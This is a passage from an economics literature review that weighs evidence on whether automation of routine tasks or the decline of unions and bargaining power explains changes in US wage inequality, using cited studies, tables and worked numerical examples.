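Groups with more displacement had slower wage growth. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, this relationship accounts for 50 to 70 per cent of the change in the American wage structure, depending on which other factors they hold constant. They allowed for the growth of the industries each group worked in, and separately measured each group's specialisation in routine jobs and its exposure to falling labour shares. The separate measures help to test whether the combination of the two matters, since under the theory routine workers should lose most in industries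 that are automating.

The approach largely avoids selection between occupations, because people do not change sex or birthplace when they change jobs. But the groups' membership still changes. More Americans went to college over the period, so people with only a high-school education in 2016 were a different part of the population from those in 1980. The wage averages also leave out people without jobs. If the lowest-paid members of a group stop working, the group's average wage is higher than it would otherwise be, and the estimate understates the group's loss.

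The 50 to 70 per cent refers to differences between the groups' average wages. It doesn't cover pay differences that open up between people of the same age, sex, race, education and birthplace. Nor does it show that middle-paid groups lost ground to those above and below them. If the lowest-paid groups had the most displacement, automation could explain most of the change in the wage structure without having produced wage polarisation.

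The figure also depends on how well labour shares measure automation. If the machinist who adds $30 an hour to output has a pay cut from $24 to $21 because the union loses power, the labour share drops from 80 to 70 per cent with no new machine. The formula would count this as task displacement and assign most of it to groups with many routine workers. To reduce this problem, the two economists also used a version that includes only the part of each industry's labour share decline that they attribute to automation.

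That version is more convincing, but it depends on separating the effects of machines from everything else that happened in the same industries. If unions weakened most in the industries that automated most, the estimate could include some of the effect of their decline. Machines may themselves also remove rents, in which case both explanations would be partly right. The calculation is strong evidence that routine workers in certain industries fell behind, but weaker evidence that they did so only because their tasks had lost value.

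### Complexity as a rival to routine intensity

Caines, Hoffmann and Kambourov (2017), in *Complex-Task Biased Technological Change and the Labor Market*, argue that wages depend on how complex a job is, and that routine intensity has little relation to pay once complexity is accounted for. They call a task complex if it requires higher-order skills such as solving problems, making decisions or communicating effectively. Their complexity index uses principal components analysis to combine 35 O*NET ratings, including originality and critical thinking.

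The complexity index often conflicts with the standard index of routine intensity, because some occupations rank high or low on both. Accountants are at the 96th percentile for routine intensity and the 79th for complexity, while bus drivers are at the 4th and 13th. Caines and colleagues classified the top third of occupations by complexity as complex and the rest as simple, then compared men's wages in the 1980 census and a large 2005 government survey.

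| Type of occupation | Growth in average wage, 1980–2005 (log points) | Change in share of employment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple and routine | +11.6 | −9.8 |
| Simple and non-routine | +11.2 | −8.6 |
| Complex | +35.7 | +17.0 |

In regressions covering 310 occupations, wages grew 30 to 35 log points more in the most complex occupations than in the least complex, even after adjusting for workers' education and other characteristics. Routine intensity made no significant difference. In one version, wages grew 3.4 log points more in the most routine occupations than in the least routine, with a standard error of about 3.2, so a penalty for routine work of more than about 3 log points is unlikely. The results for women were similar, and complexity also predicted wage growth within each of the low-paid, middle-paid and high-paid groups of occupations.

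Complexity's success in explaining wages is not in itself a problem for the task view, because complex work is much the same as abstract work, and the task models also predict that pay for abstract work will rise. The complexity ratings date from 2015, after some jobs had changed, while the routine scores date from 1977. But Caines and colleagues report similar results when they measure complexity with the older DOT.

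The more serious challenge is that, among men, wages in simple non-routine jobs such as cleaning and driving grew at almost exactly the same rate as wages in routine clerical and factory jobs. If automation had held down pay in the middle of the wage distribution, wages in the non-routine jobs should have grown faster. Caines and colleagues explain this by assuming that both kinds of job hire from the same pool of workers. In their model, routine workers replaced by machines compete for the simple non-routine jobs until pay is equal. The model therefore produces employment polarisation without wage polarisation, as they acknowledge.

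However, their comparison uses average wages, so selection could hide a change in task prices. If the least able routine workers moved into simple non-routine jobs, they would raise the average wage in the jobs they left and probably lower it in the jobs they entered. The two averages could then grow at the same rate while the price of routine work fell relative to that of simple non-routine work. Cortes's estimates, which follow the same people over time, suggest that something like this happened. This evidence is inconclusive because Cortes's manual jobs are mainly personal services, while the simple non-routine group also includes drivers and many other workers. A better test would follow individuals using Caines and colleagues' classification, and check whether the pay a person of given ability could earn as a driver or cleaner rose relative to what the same person could earn as a clerk.

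## Do shifts between occupations match the timing and shape of wage inequality?

If automation explains the squeeze on middle pay, routine jobs should have declined at about the time that wages changed. Mishel, Schmitt and Shierholz (2013), in *Assessing the Job Polarization Explanation of Growing Wage Inequality*, argued that the dates do not match. Middle-paid occupations, mostly clerical and factory work, have made up a shrinking share of American jobs since at least 1950, but wage inequality only began its long rise at the end of the 1970s. The decline in these occupations therefore can't by itself explain why inequality began to rise when it did.

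### Steady job losses and sudden wage changes

Shifts between occupations are harder to match to wage inequality in the lower half of the wage scale. In 1979 the median wage among women was 1.47 times the 10th percentile. By 1988 it was 1.91 times, because the 10th percentile had fallen by 17 per cent while the median had risen by 8 per cent. Among men, the ratio rose from 2.04 to 2.28 by 1986. The gap then stopped widening, and economists developed the task models partly to explain why.

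Mishel and colleagues compared this turning point with changes in employment. The table combines their account of wages with the occupational shares in Acemoglu and Autor's 2011 review.

| | 1980s | 1990s | 2000–07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-paid occupations' share of jobs (points per decade) | About −4.5 | About −4.5 | About −4.5 |
| Service occupations' share (points per decade) | +0.3 | +1.0 | +3.0 |
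| Growth of high-paid occupations | Fast | Fast | Slow |
| Gap between the median and the 10th percentile | Widened sharply until 1986–88 | Stable or narrower | No narrowing |
| Gap between the 90th percentile and the median | Widened | Widened | Widened |

Middle-paid occupations shrank at the same pace in all three periods, so their decline doesn't explain why the gap between middle and low wages stopped growing around 1987. Service jobs grew only slightly faster in the 1990s than in the 1980s. If that small change stopped the gap from widening, the much faster growth after 2000 should have narrowed it. The gap between high and middle wages kept growing after 2000, even though high-paid occupations had almost stopped gaining on middle-paid ones.

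In Mishel and colleagues' annual data, wages and employment in service jobs grew mostly at different times. Nearly all of the wage growth came in the late 1990s, when the service share of employment was flat, and most of the employment growth came in the 2000s, when service wages were falling. This timing is a problem for Autor and Dorn's interpretation. They found that both employment and wages in these jobs rose between 1980 and 2005, and took this as a sign of rising demand. Service pay also rose less than the median wage over the whole period from 1979 to 2007, by 3.9 per cent compared with 7.8 per cent.

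### From jobs to wages

In the usual account, automation changes the demand for occupations, which changes their pay, which in turn changes the wage distribution. Mishel and colleagues ranked occupations by their 1979 pay, divided the ranking into 100 equal groups, and measured how well each step in that account predicted the next.

| Share of variation accounted for | 1979–89 | 1989–2000 | 2000–07 |
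|---|---|---|---|
| Employment growth, by an occupation's starting pay | 21% | 17% | 4% |
| Growth in occupational pay, by employment growth | 1% | Under 1% | Almost none |
| Growth in individual wages, by growth in occupational pay at the same percentile | 12% | Under 3% | Under 3% |

The top row shows that occupations are scattered very widely around the familiar U-shaped curve of employment growth. An occupation's place on the pay scale predicts only weakly whether it grew, and by the 2000s barely at all.

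The middle row is weaker evidence against the task view than it seems, though it looks the most damaging. If displaced clerks compete for cleaning jobs until clerical and cleaning work pay the same, as in Caines and colleagues' model, employment shifts without changing relative pay. In Acemoglu and Autor's 2011 model, a worker's wage likewise depends on skill group, not occupation. A near-zero correlation is evidence against models in which workers can't easily change jobs, and against inferring wages from job counts, but it does not show that automation had no effect on wages.

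The three economists also calculated how much the wage gaps would have changed if the mix of occupations had stayed fixed. Shifts between occupations accounted for 0.8 of the 10.7 log points by which men's upper gap grew in the 1980s, and 1.0 of the 8.4 points in the 1990s. The only result that fits the task view well is for women in the 1990s, when the shifts accounted for 3.4 of 8.0 points. In the lower half, the shifts widened the gap for both sexes in the 1990s and 2000s, whereas the theory implies they should have narrowed it. However, this calculation moves people between jobs without changing what those jobs pay, so it leaves out changes in task prices, which matter most in the task models.

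### Did low-paid jobs grow before 2000?

Much of the dispute about timing arises from changes in how the Census Bureau classifies jobs. It revises its occupation codes every ten years, and no conversion table fully removes the resulting breaks in the data. The Current Population Survey coded jobs under both the old and new schemes from 2000 to 2002, which let Hunt and Nunn compare the two. When they used the old codes throughout, the lowest-paid occupations grew only slightly between 1989 and 2000. When they used the new codes for 2000 alone, those occupations appeared to grow considerably, much as in the well-known charts of the 1990s.

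After adjusting for the breaks, they found no trend in the low-paid occupations' share until about 2002. The share then rose until about 2012, before losing most of that increase. The later reversal fits Deming and colleagues' finding that the American labour market is no longer polarising. *Job Polarization in the U.S.* (Lefter and Sand, 2011) used two other ways of making the codes consistent and found that shifts between occupations were very similar in the 1980s and 1990s.

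Hunt and Nunn conclude that computers cannot be behind both rising wage inequality and employment polarisation, because computer use and inequality were both rising long before 2002. They published a later version of the paper in 2022 as *Has U.S. Employment Really Polarized?*. Their conclusion depends on a strict definition of polarisation, in which the low-paid share of employment must grow. Mishel and colleagues, who adjusted the occupation codes differently, found that low-paid occupations lost less ground than middle-paid ones in both the 1980s and the 1990s. Relative wages should follow relative demand, so this weaker kind of polarisation would be enough for the task view.

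But if employment followed much the same pattern in both decades, why did the lowest wages fall behind the median in the 1980s and catch up a little in the 1990s?

*Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) describes the critique by Mishel and colleagues as "for the most part extremely careful" and agrees that fully consistent occupation codes are essentially impossible. But Autor finds their adjusted figures anomalous. He notes that Bureau of Labor Statistics tabulations show service jobs growing before 2000, and that people without a college education moved heavily from routine jobs into service jobs.

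Mishel and colleagues attribute much of the movement of non-college workers into service jobs to rising education. Suppose 58 of 100 workers have no college education and 10 of those 58, or 17 per cent, are in service jobs. If the number without a college education later falls to 39 and 10 of them still hold the same service jobs, the share rises to 26 per cent with no increase in service jobs. This explains how a shrinking group can become more concentrated in services, which Autor thought unclear. It doesn't settle what happened to pay, because the other 29 non-college workers may have lost access to better jobs as employers automated those jobs or began to ask for degrees.

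### Sorting workers by their own wages

An occupation's average wage is a poor guide to which workers are low-paid. Hunt and Nunn found that almost 70 per cent of workers in the lowest-paid occupations were in the lowest of four wage groups in the early 1970s, but only half were by 2018. They therefore sorted workers by hourly pay instead of by occupation, using cut-offs that divided the 1979 workforce into quarters ($11.71, $17.05 and $25.25 in 2018 dollars).

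| Hourly wage (2018 dollars) | Share of workers, 1979 | Share, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| $11.71 or less | 25% | 18% |
| $11.72 to $25.25 | 50% | 47% |
| More than $25.25 | 25% | 35% |

The middle shrank, but so did the bottom, which had peaked at 30 per cent in 1983–85. Women moved up through the groups for most of the period. Men moved down in the 1980s as the middle shrank, but they partly recovered between 1992 and 2003.

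These figures are better evidence about living standards than about inequality. If everyone's real pay rose by 20 per cent, the bottom group would shrink and the top group would grow, with relative wages unchanged. The workforce also became older and better educated. Hunt and Nunn estimate that if age and education had stayed at their 1979 levels, the bottom group would have grown considerably and the upper two groups would have shrunk. This result is much gloomier, but it still doesn't show polarisation.

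To account for general wage growth, they also measured each percentile's distance from the median. Between 1973 and 2018, wages above the median moved much further above it, while those below it hardly moved by comparison. The rise of the top half is therefore the long-run change that most needs explaining. The U-shape appears mainly in the dozen or so years after the late 1980s.

In a column that RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, republished in English, the two economists suggest that rising inequality probably had several distinct causes, including labour market institutions and globalisation. Their evidence is consistent with this, but it does not show how much any of those causes mattered relative to automation.

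### What averages miss

Most of the growth in wage inequality took place among people with the same occupation. Mishel and colleagues calculated how much of the rise in wage variance reflects differences in average pay between more than 250 occupations.

| | 1989–2000 | 2000–07 |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 32.7% | 17.0% |
| Women | 6.0% | 9.9% |

The figures for the 1990s are probably too low. The survey changed its design in 1994, and the measured importance of occupation dropped that year for no obvious economic reason. When the economists removed that drop, occupation's explanatory power grew modestly in the 1990s, though by less than in the 1980s. Even so, these results fit Hunt and Nunn's estimate that 86 per cent of the rise in wage inequality since 1973 was within occupations. They also contradict Acemoglu and Autor's 2011 claim that occupation was becoming more important for pay.

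Inequality within occupations can still be related to the work people do in them. In an invented firm, two clerks earn $12 and $20 an hour and two managers earn $24 and $36. Some years later, the clerks earn $14 and $18 and the managers $22 and $38. Average pay is still $16 for clerks and $30 for managers, so a study of occupational averages would find no change. But the lowest and highest of the four wages have each risen by $2, and the two in the middle have each fallen by $2. Wages have polarised because pay became more equal in the low-paid occupation and less equal in the high-paid one.

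### Technology that replaces skill

Danieli (2022) argues in *Revisiting U.S. Wage Inequality at the Bottom 50%* that something like this happened. He starts from two facts that are hard to explain with the standard models. Routine workers are spread almost evenly across the bottom half of the wage distribution, so a lower price for routine tasks should have hurt the low-paid about as much as the middle. Middle wages also stopped falling relative to low wages around 2000, even though routine jobs kept disappearing.

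In his model, technology makes a worker's skill less important, as a calculator does for someone who is bad at arithmetic. A routine worker's output is

output = (θ^((σ − 1)/σ) + τ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

where θ is the worker's skill, τ is the level of technology and σ is the ease of substituting one for the other. If σ is above 1, better technology narrows the gap between good and bad workers. At σ = 2 the formula becomes (√θ + √τ)². Take two clerks with skills of 1 and 4.

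| | Price per unit | Less skilled clerk | More skilled clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No technology (τ = 0) | $10 | 1 unit, $10 | 4 units, $40 |
| With technology (τ = 1) | $4 | 4 units, $16 | 9 units, $36 |

Both clerks produce more, which lowers the price of their output. The better clerk loses $4 and the worse one gains $6, so average clerical pay hardly changes. This explains why economists have struggled to find a large drop in routine workers' average pay. Middle wages fall because the best-paid routine workers were near the middle of the national wage scale.

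As the wage premium for skill falls in routine jobs, the more skilled workers leave. Eventually the premium is smaller there than in manual work, and the least skilled workers remain. Further automation then lowers pay at the bottom of the wage distribution instead of the middle. Inequality in the lower half stops falling and may rise again, even if technological progress does not slow.

Danieli tested this with the Panel Study of Income Dynamics for 1980 to 2011. His method assumes each person has a fixed level of skill and lets the reward for it vary by occupation and year. The reward in routine occupations began to fall sharply in the late 1980s and kept falling for more than two decades. By 2009, routine workers were on average less skilled than manual workers. The method treats skill as a single quantity and makes the strong assumption that schooling affects pay only through skill. When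 he allowed each person's skill to differ between occupations, the skills were closely correlated.

He then measured how much of wage polarisation this could explain. When the bottom and the top both gain on the middle, the distribution of log wages becomes more skewed to the right. Before scaling, skewness is the third moment of log wages, which splits exactly into three parts:

third moment = average third moment within occupations + third moment of occupational averages + 3 × covariance of occupations' averages and variances

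The covariance is positive when better-paid occupations also have more unequal pay. In the example of clerks and managers, it rises while the averages stay the same. Danieli found that 78 per cent of the rise in skewness during the 1990s came from the covariance and about 15 per cent from the occupational averages. The remaining 7 per cent was unrelated to occupation.

These results are compatible with Mishel and colleagues' low figures, because rising skewness differs from rising variance, and Mishel and colleagues counted only differences in averages. Together, the two studies count against the claim that a falling premium for routine occupations squeezed wages in the middle, but they are more favourable to the broader idea that technology did.

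The decomposition shows where wages became more equal but doesn't identify the cause. A tight labour market or a higher minimum wage could also narrow pay differences in low-paid occupations. However, the reward for skill in routine jobs kept falling in both good and bad economic years, so the 1990s boom is unlikely to explain all of the narrowing.

### The slowdown after 2000

The two sides come closest to agreeing about the 2000s. Autor reports that growth in low-paid manual jobs accelerated again, while growth in highly paid abstract work slowed, a change he calls "unexplained". Between 1999 and 2007, real pay fell in roughly the lowest-paid 15 per cent of the occupational ranking and rose by less than 5 log points from there up to the 70th percentile.

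*The failure of automation and skill gaps to explain wage suppression*, an appendix to Mishel and Bivens's 2021 report for the Economic Policy Institute, treats Autor's account as an admission that jobs did not polarise between 1999 and 2012. That is only partly right, because the middle kept shrinking. In Autor's figures, the four main middle-skill groups fell from 60 per cent of employment in 1979 to 49 per cent in 2007 and 46 per cent in 2012. But most of the share they lost went to occupations at the bottom. This is still a serious problem for the task view, since slower growth in demand for abstract work should have slowed the rise in pay at the top.

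The Economic Policy Institute argues that the gap between top and median pay grew faster after 2000. The gap between the 95th percentile and the median widened by 0.76 log points a year from 1979 to 2000 and by 1.00 a year from 2000 to 2019, while growth in the college premium slowed from 1.00 log points a year to 0.13. The apparent acceleration depends on the choice of percentile and period, though. Mishel and colleagues' earlier paper found that the gap between the 90th percentile and the median grew more slowly among men in 2000–07 than in the 1980s or 1990s. On either measure, the gap kept widening after the college premium had nearly stalled, so rising demand for graduates can't be the main reason.

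The institute also looked for direct traces of automation in national statistics.

| Average annual growth (%) | 1973–95 | 1995–2002 | 2002–07 | 2007–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Capital | 3.8 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Computer hardware | 12.9 | 15.6 | 8.0 | 4.8 |
| Software | 16.4 | 16.3 | 6.5 | 4.2 |

If automation had sped up after 2002, these numbers should have risen, but they fell. The shares of different occupations also changed only half as fast after 2000 as between 1940 and 1980. This is good evidence against a surge of automation in the years up to 2016, but weaker evidence that automation had stopped affecting pay. A machine that costs $17 an hour and replaces a clerk paid $18 an hour adds very little to productivity, but the clerk still loses the job. Slower growth in software can also mean that firms were adding to a stock that was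 already large.

### Replies to the timing objection

A steady trend can produce a break in wages if something else changes. Suppose technology raises relative demand for graduates by 4 log points a year, and their relative supply also grows by 4. The college premium stays flat. If supply growth then drops to 2 while demand growth stays at 4, the premium starts rising by about 1.4 log points a year, at the usual elasticity of substitution of 1.4. In an interview quoted by the Economic Policy Institute, Autor says that growth in education slowed in the early 1980s while demand for graduates kept growing.

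This explanation works well for the upper half of the wage scale in the 1980s. It also accounts for how middle-paid employment could shrink for decades before 1980 while inequality stayed stable. It explains much less about the lower half, where neither the typical clerk nor the typical cleaner had a degree. It also fails after 2000, when the supply of graduates grew slowly and their wage premium barely moved.

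Autor suspects that displaced routine workers moving into manual jobs explain what happened to service pay after 2000. He cites three studies that found such moves, so the explanation has support beyond the wage data. But the tight labour market has to account for the late 1990s, when service pay rose without any growth in the service share of jobs. On this reading, automation had little to do with the only period in which low-paid workers clearly gained on middle-paid workers.

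Another reply is that the earlier decline of middle-paid jobs had other causes, because computers were still expensive. Autor notes that most of the fall in the cost of computing has come since 1980, and that computers and software grew from 8 per cent of business investment in 1950 to more than 30 per cent in 2012. Autor and Dorn's figures also show the middle shrinking more slowly from 1950 to 1970 than later. Yet blue-collar jobs lost ground faster in the 1960s and 1970s than in the 1990s. The dates also don't fit the wage data very well. Computer investment jumped most between 1990 and 2000, but inequality grew fastest between 1979 and 1982, before most offices had a personal computer. Cheaper computers are a reasonable explanation for the decline in clerical work, but a poor one for the sudden fall in the lowest wages.

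A defender of the task view could also say that occupations are the right units for testing it, because the models are about the price of work, not percentiles of individual pay. Autor plots wages by occupational rank for this kind of analysis, and notes that it understates gains among the very highest earners, who work in many different occupations. This defence is fair, because managers can gain on clerks as abstract tasks become more valuable, even if most of the growth in inequality is within each group. But the models can't fully explain why the 10th percentile stopped falling behind the median. That also requires a theory of pay within occupations, and Danieli's is the only one of these replies that supplies it.

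## Can task content be separated from bargaining power?

Most studies that relate wages to routine intensity leave out union coverage. This matters because many routine jobs, especially in manufacturing, were also unionised or paid more than similar workers could earn elsewhere. A regression that includes only the routine score will therefore count pay that workers lost through weaker unions as an effect of routine work. Approximately,

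apparent routine effect = task effect + (pay lost per point of union coverage × extra points of coverage lost per unit of RTI)

Suppose that for each extra unit of RTI, an occupation's pay grew 4 log points less and its union coverage fell 5 percentage points more. If each lost percentage point of coverage lowers pay by 0.2 log points, the fall in coverage accounts for 5 × 0.2 = 1 log point of the apparent routine effect, and the task effect is only 3 log points. We would expect the 0.2 figure if union members earned 20 log points more than similar non-members, and a larger one if non-union employers had also been matching union pay.

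The size of the error depends on how much faster routine occupations lost bargaining coverage. *Automation and occupational wage trends*, Parolin's working paper for the OECD, uses data from the 1980s onwards for 15 countries and the 50 American states. When coverage fell nationally, highly routine occupations lost it faster than others, and coverage also mattered more for their wage growth. Because the error is the loss of coverage multiplied by coverage's effect on wages, it tends to be large for routine jobs.

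Adding union coverage to the regression can overcorrect, because automation may itself weaken unions. Suppose automation caused 2 of the 5 lost points by closing unionised plants. Then 0.4 log points of the institutional effect are due to automation, and the full effect of automation is 3.4 rather than 3. *Financialization, technological change, and trade union decline* treats routine-biased technological change as one cause of union decline, and finds no consistent relationship running from union strength to routine employment. If that is right, a study that controls for unions will somewhat understate the effect of technology.

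### Tasks and unions in one decomposition

In *Occupational Tasks and Changes in the Wage Structure*, Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux (2011) included both explanations in an analysis of American men's wages since the late 1970s. They used O*NET to rate occupations on five scales. Two, automation and information content, stand for exposure to technology. The other three measure how easily the work could move abroad.

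An ordinary regression explains average pay, but polarisation is about what happens at different points of the wage scale. The three economists therefore replaced each worker's log wage with a number called the recentred influence function:

RIF = q + (τ − 1[wage ≤ q]) / f(q)

Here q is the log wage at percentile τ, and f(q) measures how tightly log wages cluster around q. The term in square brackets is 1 for workers whose log wage is q or less and 0 for everyone else. For the median, τ is 0.5. If f(q) is 0.8, everyone above the median gets the value q + 0.625 and everyone else gets q − 0.625, so the average value is q. A regression of these values on union status, education, experience and tasks estimates how each is related to the median wage. Repeating the regression at other percentiles covers the whole wage scale.

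The economists then split each change in the wage distribution into two parts. One comes from changes in workers' characteristics, such as fewer men having union jobs. The other comes from changes in how much each characteristic pays, such as a growing wage penalty for work that machines can do.

The male unionisation rate fell by 5.3 percentage points between 1988–90 and 2000–02. The estimates imply that each point of decline widened the wage gap between the 90th percentile and the median by about 0.5 log points, and narrowed the gap between the median and the 10th percentile by about 0.25 log points.

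| Men's wage gaps (log points) | 1976–78 to 1988–90 | 1988–90 to 2000–02 | 2003–04 to 2009–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper gap, total change | +10.4 | +9.1 | +2.6 |
| Upper gap, effect of fewer union jobs | +3.4 | +2.7 | Negligible |
| Lower gap, total change | +7.0 | −5.6 | +2.2 |
| Lower gap, effect of fewer union jobs | −1.5 | −1.3 | Negligible |

The loss of union jobs lowered wages in the middle relative to both the top and the bottom, because the wage advantage of union membership was largest near the median. In the 1990s, the growing wage penalty for automatable work was also largest in the middle. Both explanations predict the same U-shaped pattern of wage growth for that decade, so we can't use the pattern to determine which is right.

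Firpo and colleagues conclude that technology and union decline were both central in the 1980s and 1990s. In the 1980s, however, technology widened both gaps, which fits the older theory of skill-biased change better than the task view. After 2000, technology had only a modest effect, and the ease of moving work abroad mattered more.

Their method separates the two explanations less cleanly than it appears to, because it only accounts for whether each worker has union coverage. If a non-union factory used to match union wages and stops when the local union collapses, its machinists' pay falls while their own union status stays the same. The regression then shows lower pay for automatable work, which the decomposition would attribute to technology. The method also leaves much unexplained. In the 1990s, changes in the pay associated with each characteristic narrowed the lower gap by 8.0 log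 points, but the regression could not link 5.0 of these to any measured characteristic.

### Would stronger unions have protected routine workers' pay?

Parolin (2021) addressed the question more directly in *Automation, occupational earnings trends, and the moderating role of organized labor*. Using data on 3.3 million employed Americans from 1983 to 2017, Parolin examined whether the way the relationship between RTI and earnings changed over time depended on union coverage in the worker's state and industry.

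Where union coverage was higher, the earnings of routine occupations fell behind by less, but these occupations also lost employment share faster. Parolin estimates that if union coverage had stayed at its 1983 level, the earnings return to RTI might not have fallen, and the polarisation of occupational earnings in the 1990s might not have happened. However, the average RTI of American jobs would have fallen by 21 per cent more than it did.

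This is the strongest evidence that studies of routine wages have been measuring lost bargaining power. We would also expect this combination of higher pay and fewer jobs if unions made routine labour more expensive and employers responded by automating. The result conflicts with the finding that union strength has no consistent effect on routine employment, though the two studies used different data and measures.

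The faster job losses make the wage result harder to interpret. Parolin's data do not follow the same people from year to year, so part of the apparent protection could come from employers in heavily unionised industries dismissing their least productive clerks and machine operators, which would raise the average wage of those who remained. The estimate of what would have happened if union coverage had stayed at its 1983 level also assumes that little else would have changed, but employers facing stronger unions might have closed plants or moved them abroad.

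Kristal and Cohen (2017), in *The causes of rising wage inequality*, compared 43 American industries between 1968 and 2012, using direct measures of computers and of pay-setting institutions. They attribute about half of the rise in wage inequality to declining unions and the falling real minimum wage, and about a quarter to computerisation.

The two-to-one ratio is a useful corrective to studies that measure technology carefully but give institutions little attention. It is less informative about routine work, because an industry can buy computers for its engineers or to replace its clerks, and the task view predicts different effects on pay in the two cases. A comparison between industries, like one between places, also misses anything that happened everywhere at once, such as an economy-wide fall in the price of clerical work or a national decline in union power.

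### Contracts and tasks in France

France is a useful comparison because a government survey covers both workers' tasks and their contracts. In *Routine-biased technical change can fail*, Fana and Giangregorio (2021) used the 2005 and 2016 rounds, which cover about 15,000 and 18,000 people. They applied the same kind of percentile regression as Firpo and colleagues, and compared people in the same occupation and broad sector. They conclude that contracts and working time explain almost all the wage differences, and tasks very little.

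The table converts some of their estimates for men in 2005 into changes in monthly pay.

| Change in the workforce | 10th percentile (log points) | Median (log points) | 90th percentile (log points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time share rises by 10 percentage points | −7.7 | −2.4 | −1.6 |
| Permanent-contract share rises by 10 percentage points | +2.5 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Average repetitiveness rises by one standard deviation | −0.1 | −1.3 | −1.9 |
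| Average managing and coordinating rises by one standard deviation | +2.9 | +3.0 | +4.9 |

Repetitive work has little relation to low pay at the bottom of the wage scale, where contracts matter a great deal. Higher up, the conclusion depends on how large a change in each variable one considers. The economists compared a one-standard-deviation change in tasks with a switch from full-time to part-time work, which makes the effect of tasks look trivial. Compared with a 10-point change in the part-time share, managing other people looks more important at both the median and the 90th percentile. Neither comparison is obviously right, since one standard deviation is a large change in a national average.

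The study also compares people only within jobs, so it would not detect all clerks falling behind all managers because software had lowered the price of clerical work. This omission is serious because the task view makes its clearest predictions about differences between occupations. The economists measured monthly pay and adjusted for hours worked, so any error in that adjustment would affect the estimate for part-time work. France also had little polarisation to explain over this period. Its Gini coefficient for wages fell slightly, from 0.255 to 0.245, mainly because the lowest wages rose.

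Another problem is that contract type may itself depend on technology. Suppose an insurer pays its permanent clerks €18 an hour. It installs software that handles the difficult claims, then replaces the permanent posts with temporary ones at €16. A second insurer has no such software but already pays its temporary clerks €16. If we compare only temporary clerks, the two firms pay the same, and the software seems to have had no effect, even though it lowered clerks' pay at the first firm by €2 an hour.

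Leaving out contract type creates the opposite error. If a new law makes temporary contracts easier to use, pay may fall in offices that have bought no software, and a study of tasks could mistake this for automation. A better approach is to record each worker's contract before the software arrives and follow their pay afterwards. Fana and Giangregorio would have particular reason to do this, because they argue that firms choose new technology largely according to the balance of power between managers and workers. If so, controlling for contracts removes part of the process they describe.

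### Automation and rent dissipation

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, argue that technology and bargaining power work together, whereas the studies above treat them as rival causes and assign each a share of the effect. They start from the premise that firms gain most from automating jobs that pay a rent, meaning more than the worker could earn in the next best job.

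For example, two equally capable people work in the same town. One earns $20 an hour in a warehouse, and the other earns $27 in a factory because of a union contract. A machine could do either job for $24 an hour.

1. The warehouse keeps its worker, who is cheaper than the machine.
2. The factory buys the machine and saves $3 an hour.
3. The factory worker takes a warehouse job at $20 and loses $7 an hour.
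4. Together, the firm and the worker are $4 an hour worse off. The machine uses up $24 of resources to free a worker who adds only $20 elsewhere.

Acemoglu and Restrepo call the lost $7 rent dissipation. In the simplest version of their model, where displaced workers don't compete for other groups' jobs, the change in a group's average log wage is

(1/λ) · change in ln y − (1/λ) · δ − (μ_A/μ − 1) · δ

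Here y is total output, δ is the share of the group's work that machines take over, and λ measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another. μ_A/μ is the ratio of the average rent in the automated jobs to the average in all the group's jobs. The first term is the gain from higher output, which everyone shares. The second is the fall in demand for the group's labour, which also occurs in a competitive model. The third is the loss of rents. If λ is 0.5, δ is 10 per cent and the automated jobs pay 35 per cent more than the rest, the second term is −20 log points and the third is −3.5.

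The two economists estimated these effects across 500 demographic groups, using a measure of task displacement between 1980 and 2016, much as in their earlier work. They looked for lost rents in two ways.

The first was to compare people at different points of the wage distribution *within* each group. The lowest-paid members of a group probably earn no rents, so their pay should fall only because demand for the group's labour has fallen. Better-paid members should lose more, because some of them also lose high-rent jobs. For every 10 percentage points of displacement, wages fell by about 16 per cent in the lower part of a group's distribution, but by 25 to 30 per cent between the 70th and 90th percentiles. At the 99th percentile, the loss was close to that at the bottom, perhaps because machines could not do the best jobs. From this pattern, the economists estimated that the automated jobs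 had paid rents of about 37 per cent, or 28 per cent after adjusting for differences in working conditions.

The second check was whether displaced groups moved out of jobs that paid rents. No survey records rents, so the economists used four proxies.

| Sign that a job pays a rent | Estimated rent in automated jobs |
|---|---|
| It pays more than other jobs held by similar people | 39% |
| People who are laid off from it lose a lot of pay | 20% |
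| Few people leave it for another employer | 28% |
| Few people quit it to become unemployed | 45% |

Workers quit these jobs less often than other jobs, which suggests they were better off in them. If the high wages had only made up for unpleasant conditions such as heat and noise, quit rates would have been about the same.

Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 52 per cent of the rise in wage inequality between groups to automation. Of this, 42 percentage points come from lower demand for the displaced groups' labour and 10 from lost rents. Their earlier competitive model attributed 50 per cent to automation. They point out that if workers earn rents, a competitive model wrongly counts some of the lost rents as an effect of task displacement. For men without a college degree, including rents increases the predicted fall in real wages from automation from 2.4 to 8 per cent, which is closer to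 the actual fall of 6.5 per cent.

The 10 points should not be attributed to task content or bargaining power alone. The factory worker loses $7 only because the job paid a rent and a machine made it profitable to remove that rent. If the union had collapsed first and the factory had cut the wage to $20, the worker would have lost the same $7, but the machine would no longer have been worth buying. The wage data would be identical in both cases. Only the job count would differ, because the machine eliminates the factory job and the union's collapse does not.

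The exact split is open to doubt. The model treats the rent attached to each job as fixed, so it cannot represent a union that loses power while its members keep their jobs. The main regressions control for employment in manufacturing but not for changes in union coverage. If unions weakened most among the groups that automation displaced, better-paid workers in those groups could have lost pay as a result, producing much the same within-group pattern.

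The second method is less exposed to this problem because it holds each job's rent fixed and counts only moves between jobs, so pay cuts for people who stay in their jobs don't affect it. The two methods gave similar estimates, which suggests that most of the lost rents came from workers losing high-rent jobs rather than from rents falling within those jobs. However, trade or plant closures could also push people out of high-rent jobs, so the result still relies on the displacement measure isolating the effect of machines.

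### How institutions change the effects of the same technology

Comparing countries is another way to study the two causes together, since employers in rich countries can buy much the same machines. In *Technological Change and Labour Market Institutions and Their Effect on Employment, Wages*, Haslberger (2021) compared ten OECD countries between 1995 and 2013 and found that routine-biased change went with employment polarisation only in countries where routine jobs were in the middle of the pay scale.

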